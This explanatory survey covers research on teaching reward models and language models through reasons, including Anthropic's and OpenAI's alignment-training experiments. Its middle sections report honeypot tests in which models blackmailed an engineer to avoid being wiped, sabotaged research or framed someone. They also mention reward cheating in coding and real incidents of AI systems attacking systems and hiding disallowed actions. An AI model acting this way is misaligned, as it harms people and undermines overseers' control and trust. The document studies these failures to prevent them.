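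The rise from 0.540 to 0.820 overstates the effect of the reasons, because ReCouPLe also learned from a second task. Training on two tasks without reasons gave 0.600. With images, adding the second task alone made no difference, so the rise from 0.167 to 0.707 came from the reasons. When both learners trained on all four tasks, ReCouPLe's lead on picking shrank to 0.773 against 0.707. The strict version came last on pulling.

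The learner with the extra loss used the same reasons more simply. It learned to give the preferred clip a higher score along the reason's arrow, but the rest of its reward could still depend on colour. It did only slightly better than labels alone in the two-task tests. It helped more with images and four tasks, scoring 0.807 on picking, compared with 0.533 for labels alone and 0.960 for ReCouPLe. When Hwang and colleagues removed ReCouPLe's second term, its average over the two colour-swapped tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.726. Apparently, a learner has to both reward the stated difference and stop rewarding the others.

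All of these learners had a task description that already contained the words "larger cube", so naming the right feature in the task was not enough to keep them from using colour.

Teachers may not need to explain every choice, since ReCouPLe still scored 0.783 on picking when only a quarter of the labels had reasons. Varied wording didn't lower the score, which rose from 0.820 to 0.867 with 16 phrasings of the reason, such as "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked". Extra labels also helped more when they came with reasons. Going from 200 to 2,000 labels per task raised the score from 0.733 to 0.913 with ReCouPLe, and from 0.573 to 0.693 with labels alone.

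For the transfer test, the learners trained on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it past a wall, then judged clips of lifting it with no wall. ReCouPLe's accuracy of 0.663 was better than 0.547, but the test had only 100 pairs, and the reward still ranked about a third of them wrongly.

A program generated all of these labels and reasons. For the cubes, it paired clips of an arm taking the larger cube with clips of an arm taking the smaller one, always labelled the larger-cube clip as preferred, and always gave the same reason. In the transfer test, the program had access to the true reward and its components, such as grip and distance to the goal. It chose a reason at random, with higher odds for the components on which the preferred clip was furthest ahead. The reasons were therefore much more reliable than a person's might be.

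### Using what people leave out

An earlier paper, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), used reasons to create the missing comparisons. The researchers ask a person which of two items she prefers, which item is better on each feature, and which features mattered to her choice. Her answers about single features are *feature-level preferences*, and they have the same weight in training as her overall choice.

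The method assumes that any feature the labeller doesn't mention was irrelevant. If she prefers a large red box to a small blue one and mentions only size, the learner swaps the colours and adds a preference for a large blue box over a small red one. This is a form of the pragmatic listening in the mushroom game, where a tourist learned from what his guide left out. Peng and colleagues considered treating unmentioned features as irrelevant everywhere, but chose the more cautious option of swapping only the values found in the pair.

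They tested the method on mushrooms with six features and on the flight requests that Lin and colleagues had collected. For the flight requests, they used GPT-4 to identify which features each request mentioned. The method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than learning from labels alone. The advantage was largest when only one of the six mushroom features mattered, because the learner could then rule out the most features.

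Peng and colleagues also ran a study with 36 people in three groups of 12, and again the full method learned best. People who described the important features did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than people who only chose between mushrooms, though a study with groups this small could miss a moderate difference. Correct reasons were also unusually easy for participants to give, because the researchers had told them how to score each mushroom.

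To swap features, the method needs a list of them and a way to change one without changing the others. That is easy with a table of mushroom properties but hard with text. Peng and colleagues give the example of swapping how toxic two chatbot answers are. ReCouPLe doesn't need this list because it takes the reason as an ordinary sentence.

### Explanations that decide what an agent learns

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) studied explanations in ordinary reinforcement learning, without preference labels. The agents had to find the odd one out in a room of objects. During training, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could succeed by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

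Agents without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature for them to learn. Other agents received explanations during training that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. In the test, these agents chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time. All the agents received the same rewards, so the explanations caused the difference.

The agents had to predict the explanations rather than read them as instructions. This second task, alongside choosing an object, changed what their networks represented. Giving the agents the explanations as input did not help, perhaps because an agent can ignore its input more easily than something it has to predict. The agents started with no knowledge of language, so they needed many repetitions, but they no longer needed explanations after training.

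Explanations drawn at random from other rooms gave no benefit, and explanations about the right room that ignored what the agent had just done helped much less than ones that responded to it.

In a harder experiment, only one of the three features earned rewards, and it changed from one episode to the next. The agents had three trials in which they could change an object's colour, shape or texture and see whether choosing a unique object earned a reward. A fourth trial, with ten times the reward, tested whether they had worked out the right feature. Only agents trained with explanations learned to run these experiments. A program also wrote all the explanations in this experiment.

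In the first experiment, all the features were equally correct during training. A sentence about shape led an agent to choose by shape, and the agent would have chosen by texture if the sentence had been about texture. A mistaken explanation could presumably steer an agent just as effectively, and the agent's training rewards would not reveal the mistake.

### Partial reasons

A true reason can mislead a learner if it is incomplete. Suppose the woman gives a box 2 points for being large and 3 for being red, because red matches the playroom. She prefers the large red box to the small blue one by 5 points to 0, and says "because it is larger". Peng and colleagues' method would then add a label preferring a large blue box to a small red one. But she would give the blue box 2 points and the red one 3, so the new label is wrong. The strict version of ReCouPLe would make a similar mistake, because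 it penalises any difference in reward that doesn't come from the stated reason.

The looser version is meant for such cases, and one of Hwang and colleagues' tests supports it. They trained learners on two pushing tasks in which the background colour always matched the label, this time with four or five different reasons per task. After they swapped the backgrounds, the looser version scored 0.793 and 0.900 on the two tasks, while the strict version scored 0.713 and 0.760. A learner trained on both tasks without reasons scored 0.367 and 0.227. The strict version had done better with the cubes, where one reason explained every choice, so a designer needs some idea of how complete people's reasons will be.

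### Reasons from human annotators

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), human annotators compared 350 pairs of routes taken by a simulated off-road robot and ticked reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model had to predict both the choices and the reasons.

Adding the reasons raised the robot's success rate from 66.7% to 73.3%. Three raters who didn't know which method had produced each route favored its routes in 65.4% of their choices, up from 33.1%. But with a simple penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards and no reasons, the success rate was 75.0%, and the raters favored the routes in 68.3% of their choices. When the researchers doubled the weight of the learned reward, the success rate was 81.7% with the penalty alone, 68.3% with reasons alone, and 73.3%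 with both. The reasons may have helped mainly by steadying the learned reward, which the penalty did without needing reasons. The study didn't include a spurious feature that changed between training and testing, which is where ReCouPLe's reasons helped most.

People can also give reasons for choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain some of their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants pointed out only 9% of these 200 swaps. Wu sorted their explanations with the help of language models:

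| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Matched the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

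A vague explanation gives ReCouPLe an arrow with little connection to the choice. An invented one is worse, because the method would train the reward to account for the label using a feature that played no part in it. Bad explanations would be hard to filter out, since those people gave after unnoticed swaps were as long as ordinary ones and took about as long to write.

The experiment hid the second answer on the explanation page, while many real annotation sites keep both visible. It also does not measure how often people misreport their reasons for choices that nobody has tampered with, though Wu cites older evidence on this. Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned its position, and they described differences that did not exist.

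### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, and many of these models write out reasons before they choose an answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared such reasons with those of human experts. In one example, a user had asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same answer as the expert. The larger model, o3, gave three of the expert's four reasons, including that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised the emoji and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the text was that short.

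Even the best of the 19 models tested gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Training on verdicts alone made this worse. One Qwen model's share fell from 25% to 21%, and it increasingly praised one answer without comparing it with the other. When training rewarded the model only if both its verdict and its reasons matched the human ones, the share rose to 37%. A model trained this way also gave more accurate verdicts, scoring 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 75.7% for one trained on verdicts alone. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

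Models often reach correct verdicts for flawed reasons because a verdict has only two possible values. A model that reasons badly about two chatbot answers will still pick the better one about half the time, whereas bad reasoning about a mathematics problem will rarely lead to the right answer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found flawed reasons behind 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also found that training models to match human critiques produced better verdicts than training on the labels alone.

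Both studies take the human reasons as the standard, so a model can be marked down for a valid reason that the human annotator missed. Matching a person's reasons also doesn't prove that a model used them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether explanations reflect what reward models use when the models give only a score. Suppose an explanation says that such a model prefers an answer because it contains an example. He and colleagues add an example to the lower-scoring answer and remove the example from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first answer's score should rise and the second's should fall.

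GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time across three reward models. Explainers that He and colleagues trained on the test results passed 38% to 48% of the time. The researchers then used the explanations to find features that shouldn't affect the score and retrained a reward model to ignore them. Failing a test doesn't prove that an explanation is false, since rewriting an answer can change other things too.

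A designer could have the robot test the woman's reason in the same way, by showing her a large blue box and a small red one and asking which she prefers. Peng and colleagues' method instead assumes that she would prefer the large blue box. If she chose the small red one, the robot would learn that size was not her only reason.

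## Teaching Claude why: reasons and demonstrations compared in a language model

A language model can learn from written reasons as it does from any other text, so a developer can add reasons to its training examples without a special method such as ReCouPLe. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained Claude models on examples in which an AI behaves well and on examples in which it also explains why, then compared the models' behavior in tests.

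### Three fictional dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from many developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional scenarios where they acted as agents, using tools such as email on their own.

In one of them, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that the company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model could threaten to expose him unless he cancels. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that being shut down would stop them from pursuing their goal. In a second test the model can sabotage research, and in a third it can frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests *honeypots* because they tempt a model to misbehave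 where it can do no real damage.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's training had mostly failed to cover this behaviour, rather than accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all the safety training consisted of chats without tools. When they ran a reduced version of that training on a small Claude model, misconduct fell only slightly and soon stopped falling. They suspect that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In the research test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

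### Good conduct with and without ethical reasoning

The researchers first tried *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of data. They had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas similar in structure to the tests, collected responses to them, and used a language model to filter out those in which the AI gave in to temptation. The remaining set had about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (words or parts of words).

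This training reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15% of runs, averaged over the three tests, even though every example had shown an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the tests.

For the next set, the researchers kept the same kind of dilemma but collected new responses using an extra *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. The best version of this prompt described an AI that is open about its uncertainty, is deeply opposed to deception, and argues against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to people. The researchers removed the prompt before training, so the model was trained only on the dilemmas and responses. Training on this set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

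Two sample responses illustrate the difference. In the first, collected without the extra prompt, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats reads emails suggesting that it sabotage a rival system. It reviews its goals for safety and repair times, then refuses in one sentence, saying that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the second, collected with the prompt, an AI could falsify performance data to win an unfair comparison with another system. It explains why that would be wrong, agrees that the comparison is unfair, and plans to say so openly through the proper channels. Both AIs refuse and give a reason, but the second devotes much more of its response to ethics.

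These reasons were part of the responses themselves. The researchers had turned off extended thinking, the separate reasoning that Claude can write before it answers. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. With about 85 million tokens of responses collected under the extra prompt, misconduct fell to about 1%.

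### Advising someone else

A model trained on near-copies of a test may learn only to pass that test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which a person faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice. The person has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one example, the security architect of an electricity grid is worried about fast cyberattacks. Automatic defences that might affect more than 10% of the network need staff approval, and he asks whether to raise that limit to 20% or 25%. The AI declines to name a figure, because it doesn't know the grid and the decision should involve the company's operations staff and leadership. It asks why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests skipping approval only for measures that are easy to reverse.

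Claude produced these data from Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. It divided the constitution into parts and invented scenarios for them. It drafted each person's question and revised it to sound more natural. It then answered each question under a system prompt that encouraged agreement with the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part as closely as possible.

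A model trained on 3 million tokens of this advice did as well on the three tests as one trained on about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The table also includes an *ablation*, an experiment that leaves out one step at a time to see how much each contributes.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good conduct | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good conduct with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
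| The same with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice without the revision of the questions | 2% |
| Advice without the final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

The increase to 2% was within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewrite removed nearly all of the benefit.

The researchers also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like dilemmas. Training on examples of good conduct alone in those dilemmas had improved scores on the three tests but not on this assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on test-like dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations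 far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

The advice set contains no example of an AI using tools or protecting itself. A model that had only copied the conduct in it would have learned to give careful advice, but that would not prepare it for the email about the wipe, so the training must have changed something more general.

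### Why the constitution explains its rules

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith give Anthropic's reasons for trying this approach. They compare giving a model clear rules with cultivating its judgment. Rules are predictable, violations are easy to spot, and manipulative users have a harder time talking a model out of them. But no one can write rules for every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly can defeat their purpose. They generally prefer judgment and keep firm rules for cases such as help with biological weapons, where a mistake would be extremely harmful. They try to explain those rules too.

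They also argue that a model may draw a wider lesson from a narrow rule. Their example is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". If Claude learns to follow this rule even in unusual cases where the advice doesn't help the person, it may conclude that it "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person", and then act on that in conversations that aren't about emotions.

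A rule to always recommend professional help doesn't include the reason for it, just as the walker's route to the station showed that she avoided the grass but not how much she disliked it. A counsellor might follow the rule out of concern for the client or out of fear of a complaint. Both motives usually lead to the same recommendation, but they lead to different responses when someone only wants to talk about a bad day. A model that has learned the recommendation without the reason has to supply the reason itself. Askell and Carlsmith present this as a risk, based on Anthropic's understanding of how training narrow behaviour affects a model, and the example is hypothetical.

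Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles, but the company later wrote that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways if they are to use good judgment in new situations.

### Articles and stories

If explanations help, a developer could also train a model on them without any sample conversations. One way is *synthetic document training*, which uses machine-written articles or stories. Kutasov and colleagues started with a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. They trained it on such documents, then briefly on ordinary conversations so that it could chat.

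Some documents imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. Some of these were neutral or critical, but any words they attributed to Claude had to fit the constitution. Other documents were stories about AIs that behave well. After training on a large set that emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't mention the dilemmas in the tests. These figures cover only blackmail and come from models with little other training, so they aren't comparable with the 22% and 3% above.

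One experiment used about 12,000 stories, many of them about difficult conversations with users. The narrator described how the AI set boundaries, handled criticism of itself or stayed calm, and what it was thinking. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which part of the stories mattered, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. The stories also combine good conduct with reasons for it, so the results don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has also experimented with such stories.

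A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers asked models open-ended questions about values and beliefs. Models that did better on these questions also tended to blackmail less often, which suggests that they had learned more than the wording. But models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so a model can apparently describe Claude's values without fully treating them as its own.

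The model learned the facts of the constitution better from articles than from the same material written as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from articles, whereas training it to answer questions on an unfamiliar topic may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

They then tested whether the effect would last by giving further reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, one without the documents and three with them. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout. This was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning also aimed to make the models less harmful. A released model also trains on tasks such as coding, where it may earn reward by cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent it from learning to cheat.

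### Whether the reasons did the work

Kutasov and colleagues summarise their comparison of the first sets as "the reasons matter more than the actions". Their results fit that explanation, but the reasons were not the only difference between the sets.

The shorter account says that the company reduced misconduct to 3% by rewriting responses to include deliberation about values and ethics, which suggests that the rest of each response stayed the same. According to the longer account, the researchers collected new responses under a different system prompt, which could change everything in them. The prompt called for openness, respect for rules and deference to people, and the AI with the unfair comparison planned to document the problem and object through the proper channels, as well as refusing. The new training examples therefore showed better conduct as well as better reasons.

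The ablation has a similar problem. The final rewrite was meant to bring each answer as close to the constitution as possible, so it may have changed the recommendation, tone and level of detail as well as the reasoning. The answers before the rewrite probably already contained plenty of reasons, since advice on a dilemma usually consists largely of them. Yet training on those answers left misconduct at 19%, close to the original 22%. If reasons explain the rewrite's effect, their content or quality must have mattered, because their presence alone was not enough.

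The researchers also selected responses with a preference model, which scores how good an answer is overall, but this worked even worse than removing the bad conduct. That result counts against the idea that any better response would have been enough. However, the researchers think the model was bad at identifying good behaviour in these dilemmas, so the responses selected with it may not have been better.

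The researchers also tried at least seven system prompts, and the 3% is the result for the best one on the same three tests. Choosing the best prompt this way makes its result look somewhat better than it would on new tests, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 15% versus 3%.

More varied training data was enough to speed up improvement, even without added reasons. In another experiment, the researchers took chats in which users made harmful requests and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Models trained with reinforcement learning on a mix that included these chats improved slightly but significantly faster on the three tests.

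*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a different explanation: a language model learns to simulate many characters from its pretraining text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, training on a thoughtful answer about the electricity grid makes the model more likely to play a conscientious character, who wouldn't blackmail anyone. The reasons in the answer would then matter as signs of character, and signs of patience or candour might work just as well. This would explain why stories about ordinary difficult conversations reduced blackmail, and why Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name.

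A cleaner comparison would use one set of dilemmas, keep the refusal to each identical word for word, and change only the text before the refusal. The same model would write all the versions.

| Text before the refusal | What the version would test |
|---|---|
| A brief practical plan | The effect of good conduct alone |
| The reason that applies to this dilemma | The effect of a fitting reason |
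| A practical plan as long and as well written as the reason | Whether length and care are enough |
| A sound ethical reason taken from another dilemma | Whether moral language is enough |
| A courteous and candid message with no reason for refusing | Whether signs of good character are enough |

If the version with the fitting reason did clearly better than every other version, the improvement would be hard to attribute to anything else. Lampinen and colleagues ran a control of this kind with their odd-one-out agents and found that explanations taken from other rooms gave no benefit. For Claude, the researchers would also have to train several models on each version and test them on dilemmas they had not used to choose the data.

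### A reason as text to copy

Even that comparison would leave open what a model learns from a reason. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model reads a situation *x* and learns to predict the example response one token at a time. Suppose a response consists of a reason *r* followed by an action *a*. Training then tries to reduce

$$-\log \pi(r, a \mid x) = -\log \pi(r \mid x) - \log \pi(a \mid x, r)$$

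where π gives the probability that the model writes a piece of text. The first term on the right falls as the model becomes more likely to write the reason, and the second falls as it becomes more likely to take the action after writing it. Neither term treats the reason as evidence about a reward function, as Jeon and colleagues' model would. The calculation would be the same if the reason were false or about the weather. As far as the training method is concerned, a written reason is a demonstration of how to write reasons.

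The second term suggests how copying could change behaviour. Suppose a trained model writes an ethical reason in 96% of dilemmas. It misbehaves in 1% of those and in half of the rest, so its overall rate of misbehaviour is 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 50%, or about 3%. Another model misbehaves 3% of the time whether or not it writes a reason. Both would get the same score on the three tests. If both had to act without writing anything first, the first model would misbehave in half of the dilemmas and the second still in 3%.

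That difference matters more as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. If good conduct depends on writing the reason first, it may be less reliable in a model that can decide without writing.

Copying an explanation can still teach a learner what matters. Lampinen and colleagues' agents also only had to predict explanations, yet the explanations determined which feature they used when the features pointed to different objects. Researchers could test Claude in the same way. Two training sets would show an AI refusing to read an employee's private messages. In one, the AI would explain that the employee hasn't agreed, and in the other, that company policy forbids it. Researchers would then ask each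 model to read an employee's messages at a company whose policy allows this without the employee's agreement. If the first model refused and the second went ahead, each would have learned the reason it copied. If both did the same thing, the reasons would have made no difference to what they learned.

A written reason is therefore a value-level signal in content, because it is about what matters, but the model receives it in the form of a policy-level signal. Whether it acts as a value-level signal depends on what the model does when the reason and the copied action conflict. The success of the advice set is some evidence that it does, since the model could not have copied its later actions from the examples. But the change of character that Marks and colleagues describe could have produced the same result.

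### How far the training generalises

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence that the effect carries over, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the two released models trained on dilemmas similar to the test. The training data for later models may have included descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for their experiments because pretraining for both ended before Anthropic published the scenarios.

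Three dilemmas are also a small sample. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover, and that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work in larger models.

Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, wrote in December 2026 that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. He argued that developers increasingly need to look inside models to understand such behaviour, catch it as it happens and predict how training will affect alignment.

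Anthropic has used Kutasov and colleagues' methods in every model released since Opus 4.5, and some of these incidents were recent, so the methods have apparently not prevented all serious misconduct in them. Those models might have behaved worse without the training, but finding out would require training a version of the same model without the reasons and testing it on the kinds of work where the incidents happened.

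## Two OpenAI experiments: stories about good conduct and rewards for good conduct

Two experiments published by OpenAI in 2026 complicate the conclusion of Anthropic's comparison, which favoured reasons over bare examples of good conduct. In one, researchers trained a model on stories and articles about AIs that behave well and explain why, but its conduct in realistic tests hardly changed. In the other, researchers rewarded a model for good answers, and it improved on most tests, including tests on subjects left out of its training.

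### Stories that changed a small model

OpenAI took its stories from an earlier study, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a language model learns to misbehave from text about badly behaved AIs. Anthropic's researchers also suspect that it does.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' written goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, language models then wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, such as news reports, lecture transcripts and film plots. The AI chooses well in some documents and badly in others, and both kinds explain why it rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

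Tice and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any training as assistants.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
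| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good documents helped just as much on the textbook questions, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The benefit also remained after later training on conversations and preference labels, some of them about safety. With a prompt that asked for good conduct, the model trained on the good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. But the models only chose between two written options, and they were too weak for long tasks or tool use.

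### The same stories in a reasoning model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) trained a model about the size of o4-mini on the documents during *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant.

One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs. One of these was a synopsis of a film in which an AI called Astra checks another AI's code in a data centre and chooses honesty over deception. A second copy trained on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, such as a news feature about an AI monitor that keeps silent about a security flaw. A third copy skipped this stage.

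All three copies then learned to reason, partly through reinforcement learning on math and coding problems. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents. The copies ended up about equally capable. The researchers then gave them three sets of tests.

| Tests | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer the questions from the earlier study | Good documents did best and bad documents worst, with a smaller difference on the textbook questions |
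| Chat | Respond in seven kinds of test, including ones for deception, harmful advice and blackmail | Good and bad documents gave similar scores on five of the seven |
| Agent tasks | Work on tasks where it could secretly break rules or cheat | No significant difference on average |

The effect was clearest on questions close to the documents and faded as the tests became less like the documents. If the model had taken the AIs in the documents as examples to follow, the good and bad documents should have pushed it in opposite directions. But in the chat tests, the model scored at least as high with either kind of document as it did with none. The good documents led to better behaviour on blackmail, while the bad ones led to better behaviour on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

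Korbak and colleagues suggest that both kinds of document made the topic of AI safety more prominent for the model, whatever the AIs in them did. Knowing about failures might also help a model learn good conduct faster in later training. They compare this with work in which developers train a model on bad examples with an altered prompt. The documents might also have made the model better at noticing when it was being tested. The experiment didn't separate these explanations.

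The experiment also didn't compare documents that explain good conduct with documents that only describe it, because the good and the bad documents both explained the AI's choice. It does show that a model can train on many reasons for good conduct without behaving noticeably better in realistic tests. One possible cause is that the reasons belonged to Astra and other invented AIs, whereas many of Anthropic's documents described Claude, the character the model would later play.

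### What could explain the difference

| | The earlier study's models | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs | About 5.5 billion tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| When the model saw them | Throughout pretraining and midtraining, mixed with other text | After pretraining, with no other text mixed in |
| Later training | Conversations and preference labels, including safety examples | Reasoning examples and reinforcement learning, with no safety training |
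| Trained to reason before answering | No | Yes |
| Tests | Choices between two written actions | The same choices, plus chats and agent tasks |

Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from their tests. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, and on these the good documents gave better results than the bad ones. The documents made no consistent difference in chats and agent tasks, which only the later study included. Tice and colleagues had also seen a sign that bad documents can help. After later training, their model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary web text.

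The number of documents is a weaker explanation. When Tice and colleagues added only 500 million tokens of good documents at the end of pretraining, the model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after later training. When they spread ten times as many tokens over all of pretraining and midtraining, the rate was 13.2%. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, which is not far below the smaller amount. A more capable model may need more, though, and Korbak and colleagues list this as a possible cause.

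Reasoning training may have outweighed the documents. On six of the seven chat tests, OpenAI's model behaved better as reinforcement learning went on, and this training had more effect than the choice of documents. Anthropic's documents kept their advantage through further reinforcement learning, but part of that training aimed to make the model less harmful. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) says the evidence is mixed on whether such effects survive later training. It also notes that models can learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations, which might matter here because many of the stories are about an AI deciding not to do something.

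To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one row of the table at a time. Geodesic Research, which ran the earlier study, now accepts that training on such documents is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through a commercial developer's later training. It has started similar experiments on a 120-billion-parameter model roughly as capable as o4-mini.

### Rewarding traits in realistic scenarios

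Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded an OpenAI model for its own answers instead of training it on documents about other AIs. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks, and 12 subject areas, including health, law, engineering and games. A language model combined a trait with a subject and wrote a conversation in which it would be hard to answer well, for example because the facts were uncertain or people's interests conflicted.

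In one conversation, important visitors will arrive at a warehouse in 50 minutes, and the director wants the lights on the robots to look brighter. This requires a change to the robots' built-in software, and most of the 620 robots are busy collecting goods. The user asks for a concrete plan. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good answer, and here they are roughly as follows:

- Prefer the plan with the lowest risk to a broad update for the sake of appearance.
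- Limit any software update to a few robots that are charging and that the visitors will see.
- Specify when to stop the update and how to undo it.
- State the remaining risk plainly.

In another conversation, a user writing a blog post about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. In a good answer, the assistant withdraws the claim, invents no new sources, explains that the evidence is stronger for a different bowel disease, and offers only claims that the user can check.

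These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard material. The researchers compared this model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on only the standard material.

### Whether the scoring said what matters

The trait definitions come closest to stating values. For example, one trait is noticing an imbalance of power and helping protect the weaker party's "agency and safety". This definition describes conduct, but it also specifies whose interests need protecting.

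The published criteria for individual conversations mostly specify actions, such as withdrawing a claim, limiting an update or stating a risk. The preference for low risk over appearance ranks one consideration above another, but none of the criteria includes an explanation of why it is there.

The paper presents the criteria as a way to evaluate answers and describes no step in which the model reads them. So the feedback the model receives is a score, which is evaluative feedback, like the slider people used to train a virtual dog. Suppose one answer about the robots meets all four criteria and another meets two. Training makes answers like the better one more likely, but the score doesn't show which criteria the other answer missed or why they matter. The model can learn this only from the pattern of scores over many answers.

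The designers' view of what matters therefore influenced the training through their choice of traits and criteria, without being explained to the model. The variety of subjects may have partly made up for the missing explanation. A robot could learn more about the walker's dislike of grass by watching her in several towns. Similarly, a model that has to earn reward in law, health and engineering can't rely on a habit that works in only one of them.

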